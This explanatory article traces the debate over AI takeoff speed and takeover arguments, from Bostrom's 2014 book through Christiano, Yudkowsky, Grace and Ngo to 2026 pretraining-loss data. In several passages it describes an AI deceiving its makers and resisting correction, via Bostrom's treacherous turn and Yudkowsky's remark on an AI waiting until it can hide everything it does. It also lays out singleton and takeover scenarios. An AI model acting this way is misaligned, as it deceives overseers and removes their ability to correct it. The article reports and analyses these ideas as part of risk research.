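# How early objections to AI takeover arguments returned in the slow-takeoff and AI-services critiques of 2018 and 2019

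## The 2014 takeover argument and the premises its critics attacked

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence takes control of the world's future from people. The best-known argument that this could happen comes from *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. He argued that a single AI system might improve so quickly that it would outpace every rival, and that nobody could then correct it if its goals were wrong. The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*), and objections began the same month. They returned in longer and more careful versions in 2018 and 2019, several of them from people who shared Bostrom's worry about advanced AI and doubted only his account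 of how things would go wrong.

Bostrom hedges a great deal in *Superintelligence*. He warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong, and says his argument doesn't require a breakthrough to be near. He also doesn't set the argument out as numbered premises. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that he often leaves his conclusions implicit, so critics have to reconstruct his reasoning before attacking it. Any summary is therefore a reconstruction, though the main steps are clear enough.

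### From human-level AI to catastrophe

The argument begins when AI reaches human level, by which Bostrom means a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Later writers mostly prefer the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), for AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

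In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic reason to expect a takeoff. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. This feedback loop, which speeds up progress, is called an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thought it would probably follow soon after human-level AI. The experts in the surveys he cites were less sure. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty.

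If the intelligence explosion happens inside one project and runs fast enough, that project may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, and that technology sufficient to rule the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

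A project with such an advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government with real authority would count, and a singleton need not be cruel. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form one, partly because people are reluctant to take large gambles and have trouble keeping their own side loyal.

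The outcome then depends on the system's goals. Bostrom holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, illustrates this with an agent as clever as Einstein whose only final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom adds that very different final goals call for similar means: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction and to take resources that people need. The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend (Bostrom writes of the "control problem").

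Bostrom argues that an AI's good behaviour in the laboratory would be poor evidence of good behaviour later, because it might behave well while weak and turn on its makers once strong. He calls this the treacherous turn. In his example, an AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor works out that the most effective way is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. It goes ahead if it is already too strong to stop, and otherwise may hide the idea until it is. The possibility of such a turn is much of why he writes in the preface that humanity will probably get only one chance.

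### The growth formula and the crossover

Whether one project could pull so far ahead turns on speed, and for this Bostrom offers a small model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

Optimization power (O) is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance (R) is how much of that effort a given improvement requires. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that owns it, and the rest of the world. At first, nearly all of it comes from people. The *crossover* is the point where the system contributes more than the project and the rest of the world combined.

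The crossover matters because it can turn linear growth into exponential growth. In a simple example, intelligence I is measured in units of one human-level system and starts at 1, while recalcitrance R stays constant at 1. If people outside the system supply a steady 1 unit of effort, intelligence grows by 1 unit a year, so after t years I = 1 + t. If the effort O instead comes from the system and is proportional to its intelligence, with O = I, then dI/dt = I, so I = eᵗ and intelligence doubles about every eight months.

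In a mixed case where outsiders supply 99 units of effort, the system supplies I, and R is 100, the starting pace is again 1 unit a year.

| Years after human level | Steady outside effort only | Outside effort 99 times the system's at the start | System's own effort only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.1 | 148 |
| 10 | 11 | 11.5 | about 22,000 |

In the middle column, the feedback loop exists from the first day but has made almost no difference after ten years, and crossover takes about 68 years. So the premise that "AI will help to improve AI" does not by itself imply an explosion on any interesting timescale. The system's share of the work must also become large soon, and the formula does not specify when that happens. The researcher Katja Grace (2014) drew a similar contrast in *Superintelligence 6*, written for the online reading group she ran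 on the book. She compared two projects growing at the same initial pace, and the one that supplied all its own inputs took off far sooner and more abruptly than the one that began with mostly outside help.

Recalcitrance matters just as much. If it rises in step with intelligence (R = I), a system that does all its own improving grows only linearly. If it falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I), the equation gives infinite intelligence after one year, which means it no longer describes anything. Bostrom knew this, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, pointed out in his defense in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. One of his sample curves reaches infinity at 18 months, and he remarks there that physical limits would break the assumptions first. MIRI also stressed that he offers the equations only as illustrations. The formula is close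 to a definition, so the argument has to come from what one believes about O and R.

On recalcitrance, Bostrom gives several reasons why it might be low around human level:

- A single missing insight might hold up human-level AI while everything else falls into place. When the insight came, the system could leap from below human level to far above it.
- People may misjudge the scale. Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks large to us and is tiny on the full range of possible minds, so that an AI creeping upward past mice and chimpanzees might cross it in about a month.
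- Unread text might be waiting. Bostrom imagines a system that understands what it reads as well as a ten-year-old does, and reads as fast as TextRunner, a University of Washington program that worked through 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks it would have mastered the Library of Congress.
- Spare computers might be waiting too. A program that first ran on one personal computer could expand by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, and custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred.

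The last two are cases of what Bostrom calls an *overhang*, a stock of unused resources that suddenly becomes valuable once the right software exists. Both depend on developers reaching human-level AI without having already used that stock.

Bostrom expects optimization power to increase twice. First, a system that reached human level would attract money, researchers and computing power. Then, after crossover, each gain in the system's ability would add to the effort behind the next gain. He therefore sees a real possibility of a takeoff lasting years or less even if recalcitrance stays flat or rises slightly. Because he thinks recalcitrance will probably fall, he concludes that such a takeoff is likely, though he does not exclude a slower one. He also concedes that a transition of this speed and size has no precedent outside myth and religion, a point Grace thought deserved more weight than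 he gave it.

### How fast is fast

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last, according to Grace's summary and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Grace helped to start. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Duration matters because a society can write laws and train specialists over decades, but in a few hours it can only do what it prepared beforehand.

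Duration also links the formula to the fear of one dominant project, because an ordinary lead becomes decisive only when growth is extremely fast. In the historical technology races that Bostrom reviews, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). If two projects follow the same exponential curve six months apart and capability doubles every eight months, the leader is about 1.7 times as capable as the follower, which would be a commanding position in business but hardly enough for world domination. If capability doubles every week, the same six months amount to 26 doublings, and the leader is about 67 million times as capable. This calculation ignores theft, imitation and published research, all of which would help the follower.

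The word "slow" changes meaning between Bostrom and the later literature. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has known. So slow takeoff in Christiano's sense is a continuous acceleration in which weaker AI transforms the world first, and it may still take only a few years. Bostrom would have called a takeoff of that length moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, used "slow" for takeoffs lasting years or decades and "fast" for those lasting months, weeks or days.

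The meaning of "fast takeoff" shifted in the same way. In the later debate it usually means that one system or small group leaps ahead before weaker AI has transformed the world, which some authors call "foom". The two camps disagree less about how many months takeoff will last than about what the world will look like just before the most powerful systems arrive.

### Three premises under dispute

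Critics have attacked the argument at many points, but three premises drew most of the fire, and they can fail separately.

One premise the critics attacked was a sudden jump in AI progress. Later writers call this a discontinuity, a single advance that moves a measure of progress far above its past trend. They measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate, so an advance that delivered a decade's worth overnight would be a ten-year discontinuity. Grace objected in 2014 that Bostrom's reasons were too qualitative to show that AI would behave differently from other technologies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suggested in 2015 that AI research might run into a wall of growing complexity that also limits human intelligence.

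Another premise is that capability would be concentrated in one project. The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued about this with Yudkowsky for years, objected in 2014 that intelligence covers many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no way for one project to outpace the world. Hanson calls the underlying issue lumpiness, meaning the extent to which progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Christiano, in a guest note that Grace published in October 2014, objected that new technologies normally spread and that larger groups overtake small ones that start with a lead. If these critics are right, a multipolar outcome is more likely, in which power stays divided among several AI systems, firms or states.

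The remaining premise is that the AI that takes off is a unitary agent, a single system that pursues its own goals across many domains and over long periods. The steps about wrong goals and treachery assume such an agent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had objected in 2012 that developers could build AI as a tool that informs people and has no goals of its own. Bostrom's book considers such possibilities in a section on tool AIs and a chapter on multipolar scenarios, and Grace's *Superintelligence 5* summarises his account of "collective" superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together. The takeover scenario nonetheless relies on one agent. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler offered a full alternative, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a model in which general ability comes from a growing collection of task-focused systems, including systems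 that develop new ones.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace's *Superintelligence 8* quotes, made a narrower objection in 2014. He doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

The premises support one another, but one can be false while the others are true. A jump in capability makes concentration of power much more plausible, as the arithmetic about six-month leads shows, but a project could in principle also become dominant by growing slightly faster than everyone else for a long time. Even if AI took the form of task-focused services, one company could own all of them. And a world of competing AI agents might go badly for people even if no agent were dominant. Refuting one premise therefore weakens Bostrom's scenario but does not show that AI is safe.

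Brundage, who reviewed the book in 2015 while at Arizona State University, called it by far the best work on its subject and thought it had demolished the view that people could go on ignoring the risks of superintelligence. But he wrote that it "hardly settles the issue" of a rapid intelligence explosion followed by a global takeover, and he cited Hanson, Grace and Bengio as unconvinced. Brundage thanks Grace for comments on his drafts, so their views are not wholly independent. He thought that settling the issue would take a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved, which the field did not have. Brundage thus regarded both the jump in capability and the dominance of one project as open questions, but he found the argument from wrong goals to catastrophe persuasive and did not object to its picture of a single system with final goals.

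### Main texts, 2014 to 2020

- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* in July, and Hanson answers the same month with "I Still Don't Get Foom". LessWrong's reading group, which Grace leads on that online forum, works through the book in weekly posts from September into the following year. Christiano's dissent appears there in October.
- **2015:** Bengio voices his doubts in *Popular Science* in January. Brundage's review appears in August.
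- **2016:** The essayist Gwern Branwen replies to the tool-AI objection in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) write the first version of a paper on policy for superintelligent AI.
- **2018:** Christiano publishes "Takeoff Speeds", and Grace's AI Impacts examines the case for discontinuous progress. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, gives the talk "How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?"
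- **2019:** Drexler publishes *Reframing Superintelligence*. Richard Ngo separates the arguments for AI safety from one another in "Disentangling Arguments for the Importance of AI Safety", and Tom Adamczewski traces how they had changed in "A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk". Christiano describes catastrophe without a sudden jump in "What Failure Looks Like".
- **2020:** Garfinkel sets out his criticisms at length in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and Ngo rebuilds the case for concern in "AGI Safety from First Principles".

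## Christiano's argument that AI progress will be continuous

The early doubts about speed were about the feedback loop itself. In her October 2014 reading-group notes on Bostrom's growth formula, Katja Grace questioned whether the crossover marks anything important and whether more effort reliably buys faster progress. Both doubts are understandable. A project that gets 51% of its improvement from its own AI grows hardly any faster than one that gets 49%, so passing the halfway mark changes little by itself. And the formula makes progress proportional to effort, whereas ten times as many researchers may produce much less than ten times the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and use up the easy ideas. Bengio's suggestion in January 2015 that AI research might meet a wall of complexity concerned the formula's other term, recalcitrance, which such a wall would raise.

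Both objections lose their force if the loop is strong. Christiano's argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) doesn't rely on the loop being weak. He accepts that AI will improve AI, and he expects the process to become extremely fast. But he disputes that the world will look more or less ordinary until shortly before that happens.

### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make. The slightly worse AI would speed up economic growth almost as much and confer almost as much military power. By the same reasoning, still weaker systems would come before that one, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed.

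Christiano argues that financial incentives will make AI progress continuous. If a project can raise $10 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the economy, since half a year of enormous profits would have repaid the cost. The same reasoning applies to weapons. If the final system would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less, sooner, on a large military advantage and used it to seize the project.

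Christiano thought this mattered because safety plans depend on what the world is like when people carry them out. He imagined people acting while everything was "already going crazy", and he thought believers in a fast takeoff were planning for a world much like 2018, except that somebody was about to gain a decisive advantage. One reader, explaining MIRI's side, said the dispute was about whether people would have a "proto-AGI" nearly as good as AGI in every strategically relevant respect before they had AGI.

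### The output test

Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output, the total value of everything that people produce, and he predicted that takeoff would be slow in this sense. World output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. The corresponding growth rates are as follows.

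| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly today's pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The word "complete" is needed because, in a growing economy, any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubles. If the two intervals could overlap, the condition would be trivially met, so the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. In a fast takeoff as Christiano describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

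According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Elsewhere he put the chance of a one-year doubling of world output with no four-year doubling before it at about 30%. He said he had set that threshold roughly where it would break any plausible historical precedent. He gave the more extreme world that Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a 10% to 20% chance.

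Growth can pass the test and still lead to an intelligence explosion, and Christiano expects one. Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the last, beginning with an eight-year doubling. The eight-, four-, two- and one-year doublings take fifteen years, and every later doubling fits into the sixteenth. This is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a fixed date if physical limits didn't stop it. In 2021, Christiano described the same sort of curve for AI research, in which AI doubles the pace of the whole field, doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He rules out skipping the earlier, slower doublings.

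This separates him from Robin Hanson, although he described Hanson as a central example of a slow-takeoff proponent. Hanson's case includes many detailed claims, for example that intelligence is messy and has lots of parts. Christiano disagreed with many of these claims, called them irrelevant to the conclusion and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument. He had a point, because his own argument would still hold if intelligence did have a simple core, as long as people built weak versions of that core before strong ones.

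### Chimpanzees and humans

Human evolution is the most striking precedent for a jump in AI capabilities. Humans and chimpanzees diverged only a few million years ago and their brains are similar in many ways, yet only humans build nuclear reactors. If modest changes to a brain could make that much difference, modest changes to an AI might too.

Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for anything like usefulness. It selects traits for their immediate effect on reproduction, and it acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge on to the next generation. A trait that isn't being optimized can improve suddenly while the optimized one improves slowly. AI developers, by contrast, will choose whatever makes their systems more useful at every stage, so an AI comparable to a chimpanzee should already be quite valuable.

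He adds that the human case is weaker evidence the more likely this explanation was in advance. Suppose that, if intelligence is an ordinary technology, there was a 30% chance that evolution would produce an abrupt jump because it was selecting for other things. Seeing such a jump then favors the view that intelligence inherently tends to improve in jumps by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. That is real evidence, but it is too weak to make a theory probable if it looked very unlikely beforehand.

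A reader raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as an average person's but who was vastly better at making technology. Christiano granted that his reply was somewhat weaker here, because evolution had come closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He then tried an analogy with running. The standard deviation of finishing times in one half-marathon was over 10%, so he equated the step from an ordinary person to von Neumann with making a car go 50% faster. He looked up the land speed record and found that successive 50% gains had taken around eight years each, less than he expected. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, the same step would take AI less than a year. Christiano remarked that the analogy now seemed to undermine his point.

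Richard Ngo made the most careful criticism in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He split Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much smoother if evolution had been selecting all along for culture, by which he meant the ability to absorb other people's knowledge and build on it. The second is that people will continually pursue simple, powerful improvements to their AIs. He gave the first claim a probability of 50% and the second 30%.

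Ngo disputes the claim that evolution would have been smoother under better-directed selection, citing experiments by Lewis and Laland on how skills pass between individuals. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten steps on average before someone copies it wrongly. At 95% it lasts twenty, and at 99% a hundred. So culture may suddenly become worth having for a species whose memory and social skills improve steadily. In that case the jump comes from the nature of minds, and better-directed selection would have produced it too. A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills in circulation could still grow gradually. Ngo thought that was a good point, but suspected that accurate copying matters more when skills build on one another.

 

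Ngo is even more doubtful about human developers. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*, so people can overlook a powerful idea too. Because computing power keeps growing, an insight that arrives late can be applied to more hardware and may produce a bigger jump. Developers also can't always train for what they want, so they may train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills generalize, as happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. General ability would then be a by-product of training, much as culture was a by-product of evolution.

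Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments. He wrote that the argument only requires people to select for something different than evolution did, not to be cleverer than evolution. He gave the analogy of a physicist who picks up abstract algebra quickly after years of physics. The improvement is abrupt because the physicist wasn't trying to learn algebra before. Even if people were as bad at optimizing as evolution, Shah would expect continuous progress so long as they judged AI systems by their usefulness. This is a better reply to the *Perceptrons* example than to the point about measurable tasks, which is that developers may be unable to aim at usefulness directly.

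A commenter multiplied out Ngo's probabilities and asked why he wasn't about 85% confident that Christiano was wrong. Ngo, who had moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff, answered that a reply to a reply to an argument leaves out most of the relevant considerations, so even a strong result there should not change one's view of the original question much.

Yudkowsky returned to the chimpanzee example in September 2021, when he went through Christiano's essay passage by passage in an online chat and then debated him there. He thought it mattered little what evolution had selected for. Natural selection had added a fairly small number of genes to an ape, and the resulting animal's talent for chipping handaxes and outwitting its neighbors extended to building spaceships. He concluded that some small changes to a mind have enormous effects, and that AI developers might hit on one.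 In his view, Christiano had given a reason why AI could develop differently, but had then treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

### Self-improvement and thresholds

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In the 2021 debate he described total progress as a sum, *x* + *y*, where *x* is the human contribution and *y* the faster-growing contribution of AI. Suppose *x* grows 10% a year while *y* starts at a hundredth of *x* and doubles every year. The total grows 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth, 59% in the ninth and 82% in the eleventh. AI's contribution overtakes the human one late in the eighth year, which is Bostrom's crossover. Growth speeds up a great deal around then but doesn't jump suddenly, so the crossover looks about as undramatic as Grace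 had suspected.

Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops don't behave like this near a threshold. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the reaction grows or dies out depending on whether the multiplication factor is above or below one. Over ten thousand generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the reaction to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000, even though the two piles are engineered almost identically. Yudkowsky accepted that a mediocre self-improver would come before a better one, but thought the gap might be a month or an hour.

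He made a similar point about concealment. An AI has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, and reason to act once it can hide everything, so a small gain in skill completely changes its behavior. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn again, and it is a serious problem for the step from "slightly worse" to "nearly as powerful", because an ability's effects need not grow in proportion to the ability.

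Christiano asked why AI's contribution to AI progress should stay negligible until AI could double its own ability in ten seconds. He argued that it should overtake the human contribution when the two are about equally fast, with an AI doubling time more like a year. If the last system could explode in a day, an earlier one could have exploded in a month and would have done so first. The nuclear example doesn't fully answer this argument, because it assumes that a pile below the threshold is useless, whereas an AI that speeds up human researchers is useful long before it can work without them. Christiano did think a hard takeoff very likely in one case, if people would not or could not use AI for AI research and then one day changed course.

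### A missing insight

Perhaps AI lacks one key idea, and everything will change once somebody has it. Christiano thought this uncommon in the history of technology and saw little sign of it in AI, where past applications had depended relatively little on single insights. He also considered the possibility that the missing ingredient is *universality*, the ability to keep learning without limit. If it is so valuable, designers will give up speed and accept higher costs to get it as early as they can, and the first universal systems will be weak ones. (AI Impacts worked through a longer list of such arguments in the same year.)

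One reader suggested that the missing ingredient might be an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly as problems get larger. Such a discovery can make a program a hundred times faster at once. Christiano asked for examples with significant economic impact and said that even one would shift his view a bit. The reader could offer only an unpublished result in a niche field. The reader explained that once many people care about a problem, they soon find nearly the best algorithm, so large jumps remain possible only on problems that hardly anyone works on.

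Christiano and Yudkowsky's underlying disagreement is about how thoroughly investors search for breakthroughs. Yudkowsky argued that they can miss them, citing the Wright brothers' airplane, the first atomic pile and Bitcoin. No earlier cryptocurrency used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and carried 10% of its transactions. Before the airplane and the atomic bomb, vast sums went into transport and weapons, but very little went into the particular work that produced the breakthroughs. He thought a world-ending AI could likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry. For Christiano to be right, the path to AGI would have to be common knowledge, with many rich competitors already following it.

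Christiano thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, produced a jump in performance because the field had passed from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He estimated that the jump was equal to a few years of progress. He predicted that by the time AI was dangerous, the industry would have spent trillions of dollars and nobody would find such cheap gains. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

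In the first part of *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, made the fullest recent case for a missing insight. He argues that large language models will not reach superintelligence, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more as a brain does, eventually will. His argument challenges Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI is nearly as useful. Language models were useful early because they imitate what people have written. A system that had to work everything out for itself would lack this advantage, so it might seem irrelevant until it was almost able to surpass people. Byrnes guesses that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research.

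If Byrnes is right about the gap, a small group could cross it before anyone else noticed. But this argument holds only if language models stall and don't find the new method themselves. If they found it, the new kind of AI would be one more product of an acceleration already under way. The jump Byrnes describes could also come after language models had doubled world output. Christiano's stated test would then be met, even though he was wrong on the point he cared about.

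### The record in 2026

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures on the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They are the closest thing to a direct measurement of the pace of AI. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, but it is also a good way to check for a jump in AI progress.

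In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in five years at the old rate.

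*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had improved greatly by GPT-6.2. This was a sharp bend in the trend, but not a discontinuity in the sense of a single advance far above it. Christiano's view allows for bends, since he had predicted a "somewhat rapid change in derivative" when AI's contribution overtakes that of people.

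AI's contribution may not have caused this bend. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and used computing power that was already available. If so, the earlier rate was artificially low and the factor of seven overstates the acceleration. Mowshowitz's reading of the earlier data fits this explanation. On his reading, the base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly despite being nearly three years apart, and almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. If gw is right, the episode is a small example of the overhang that Bostrom described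 and Ngo worried about, and it produced a steep climb over several months.

The measurement also has weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test sample was small. The loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's own loss curve.

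Broader measures of ability look smoother. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while two general indexes of capability do not. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use long outputs. Capability scores do show an earlier change of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped once, then rose two to three times as fast as before. On the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best.

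So the loss data partly support each side, but Yudkowsky had never accepted them as a test of his view. In 2021 Christiano asked him whether such curves would look distinctive when AI reached the "real core of generality". Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology might produce no big jump on existing tasks and improve much faster on others that few people were watching. When Pachocki's figures came out, Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That complaint about the measure is fair, but it also means that a smooth curve can't count against his view, which was Christiano's main frustration throughout their debate.

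Christiano's test measures world output, which is still growing at about 3% a year. Neither the four-year doubling nor the one-year doubling that would settle the matter has begun, so the prediction remains open. But AI laboratories are advancing quickly while the economy grows slowly, which fits poorly with the view that weaker AI will transform the world first.

Yudkowsky had predicted a gap of this kind. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until, as he put it, everybody falls over dead. He argued that laws and bureaucracies limit much of the economy, so cleverness alone won't speed it up. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but the vaccine would still wait years for approval. Christiano answered that regulation was unlikely to hold back the whole world, and pointed to factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips as places where AI could raise output. The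 two came close to agreeing on an earlier sign. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused world output to grow by 10% in a year, that would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true.

A takeoff could also count as fast by Christiano's test without a sudden jump in ability. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* predicts that AI will automate AI research before it automates the wider economy, so by the time AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it could do more than 20% of the work of improving itself. The essay gives even odds that the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes less than three years, which is shorter than the four years Christiano's test requires. The takeoff would then count as fast unless output starts to double well before AI reaches 20%.

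## Tests of the reasons to expect a sudden jump

Christiano and Yudkowsky each relied on a few cases when they argued about airplanes, Bitcoin and the first atomic pile. By then, Katja Grace had spent years studying how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, and whether anything about AI makes a jump more likely than usual.

### From a reading group to a research program

Grace announced in *Superintelligence reading group* that she would run the discussions of Bostrom's book for MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky had founded. In *Superintelligence 6* she rewrote Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff as ten numbered steps and said she didn't think it held. She thought the most controversial step was an assumption Bostrom hadn't stated, that rapid progress around human level would either become explosive by itself or bring the crossover close.

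Bostrom expected AI progress to speed up once AI reached human level, because success would attract money and talent. Grace also made a first, small check of this against history, using renewable energy, which she chose before seeing the data because she expected its funding to have been unstable. Rich countries had raised that funding steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the measures of technical progress bore surprisingly little relation to it, and some followed nearly straight lines. This was only one example, and she said she hadn't looked into it closely.

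AI Impacts then investigated the historical question, starting with a case study, *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, published on December 31, 2014. It began a general study of technological discontinuities in February 2015. That August, it offered $50 to $500 for each good example of a jump, because it knew of only two, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors.

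The theoretical half of the program was AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a list of arguments published in February 2018, the same week as Christiano's essay. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), Grace wrote that the debate had gone on for years without changing many minds and that much of the evidence existed only in private conversations, so she wanted to put it in writing.

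AI Impacts first estimated the chance of a large jump in technologies in general. It put this chance very low because it had verified only about five advances that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. It then examined eleven arguments that AGI is an exception, and for most of them it listed findings that would change its mind.

### Why AGI might be an exception

The intelligence explosion is the best known of the eleven reasons. AI Impacts noted that a feedback loop isn't strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though a loop that sped up enough would look like one. It objected that feedback loops are common and very few produce runaway growth. Grace had worked through an example in 2014, in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. They save 0.05%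 of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take nearly 1,400 such improvements.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the existence of a loop settles the matter, but it has less force against Bostrom's case, a system that does most of the research itself. AI Impacts said it would find the argument strong if somebody showed that this loop would be unusually fast and persistent, or if quantitative models implied very fast growth. Such models now exist, and their results differ. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord found that growth toward infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest. He also drew attention to how long each trip around the loop takes. If each trip doubles capability, then over a year capability grows by a factor of 2 when a trip takes a year and 4,096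 when it takes a month.

Grace later narrowed what her historical evidence could show. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she told the interviewer Daniel Filan that a strong intelligence explosion would be so unusual that one couldn't dismiss it just because other technologies don't jump. The historical evidence still applies to the period before crossover. For an explosion to arrive without warning, AI's ability to do AI research would have to go from poor to very good all at once, which would be the same kind of jump that the evidence covers.

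Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence might rest on one algorithm. If a technology is both simple and valuable, people may discover it in one or two steps, each bringing enormous progress. Human intelligence seems to have evolved fairly quickly, and some people suspect that a great deal of intellectual work requires little beyond the mental moves needed for the board game Go. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused jumps. Anyone who thinks intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions needs a reason for thinking so.

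Researchers may also already have the algorithm, and AI Impacts mentioned deep learning as a candidate in 2018. If so, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware and making adjustments, which would normally give continuous progress. So the argument works best if there is a simple key to intelligence that nobody has found yet, which is close to the position Steven Byrnes defends today.

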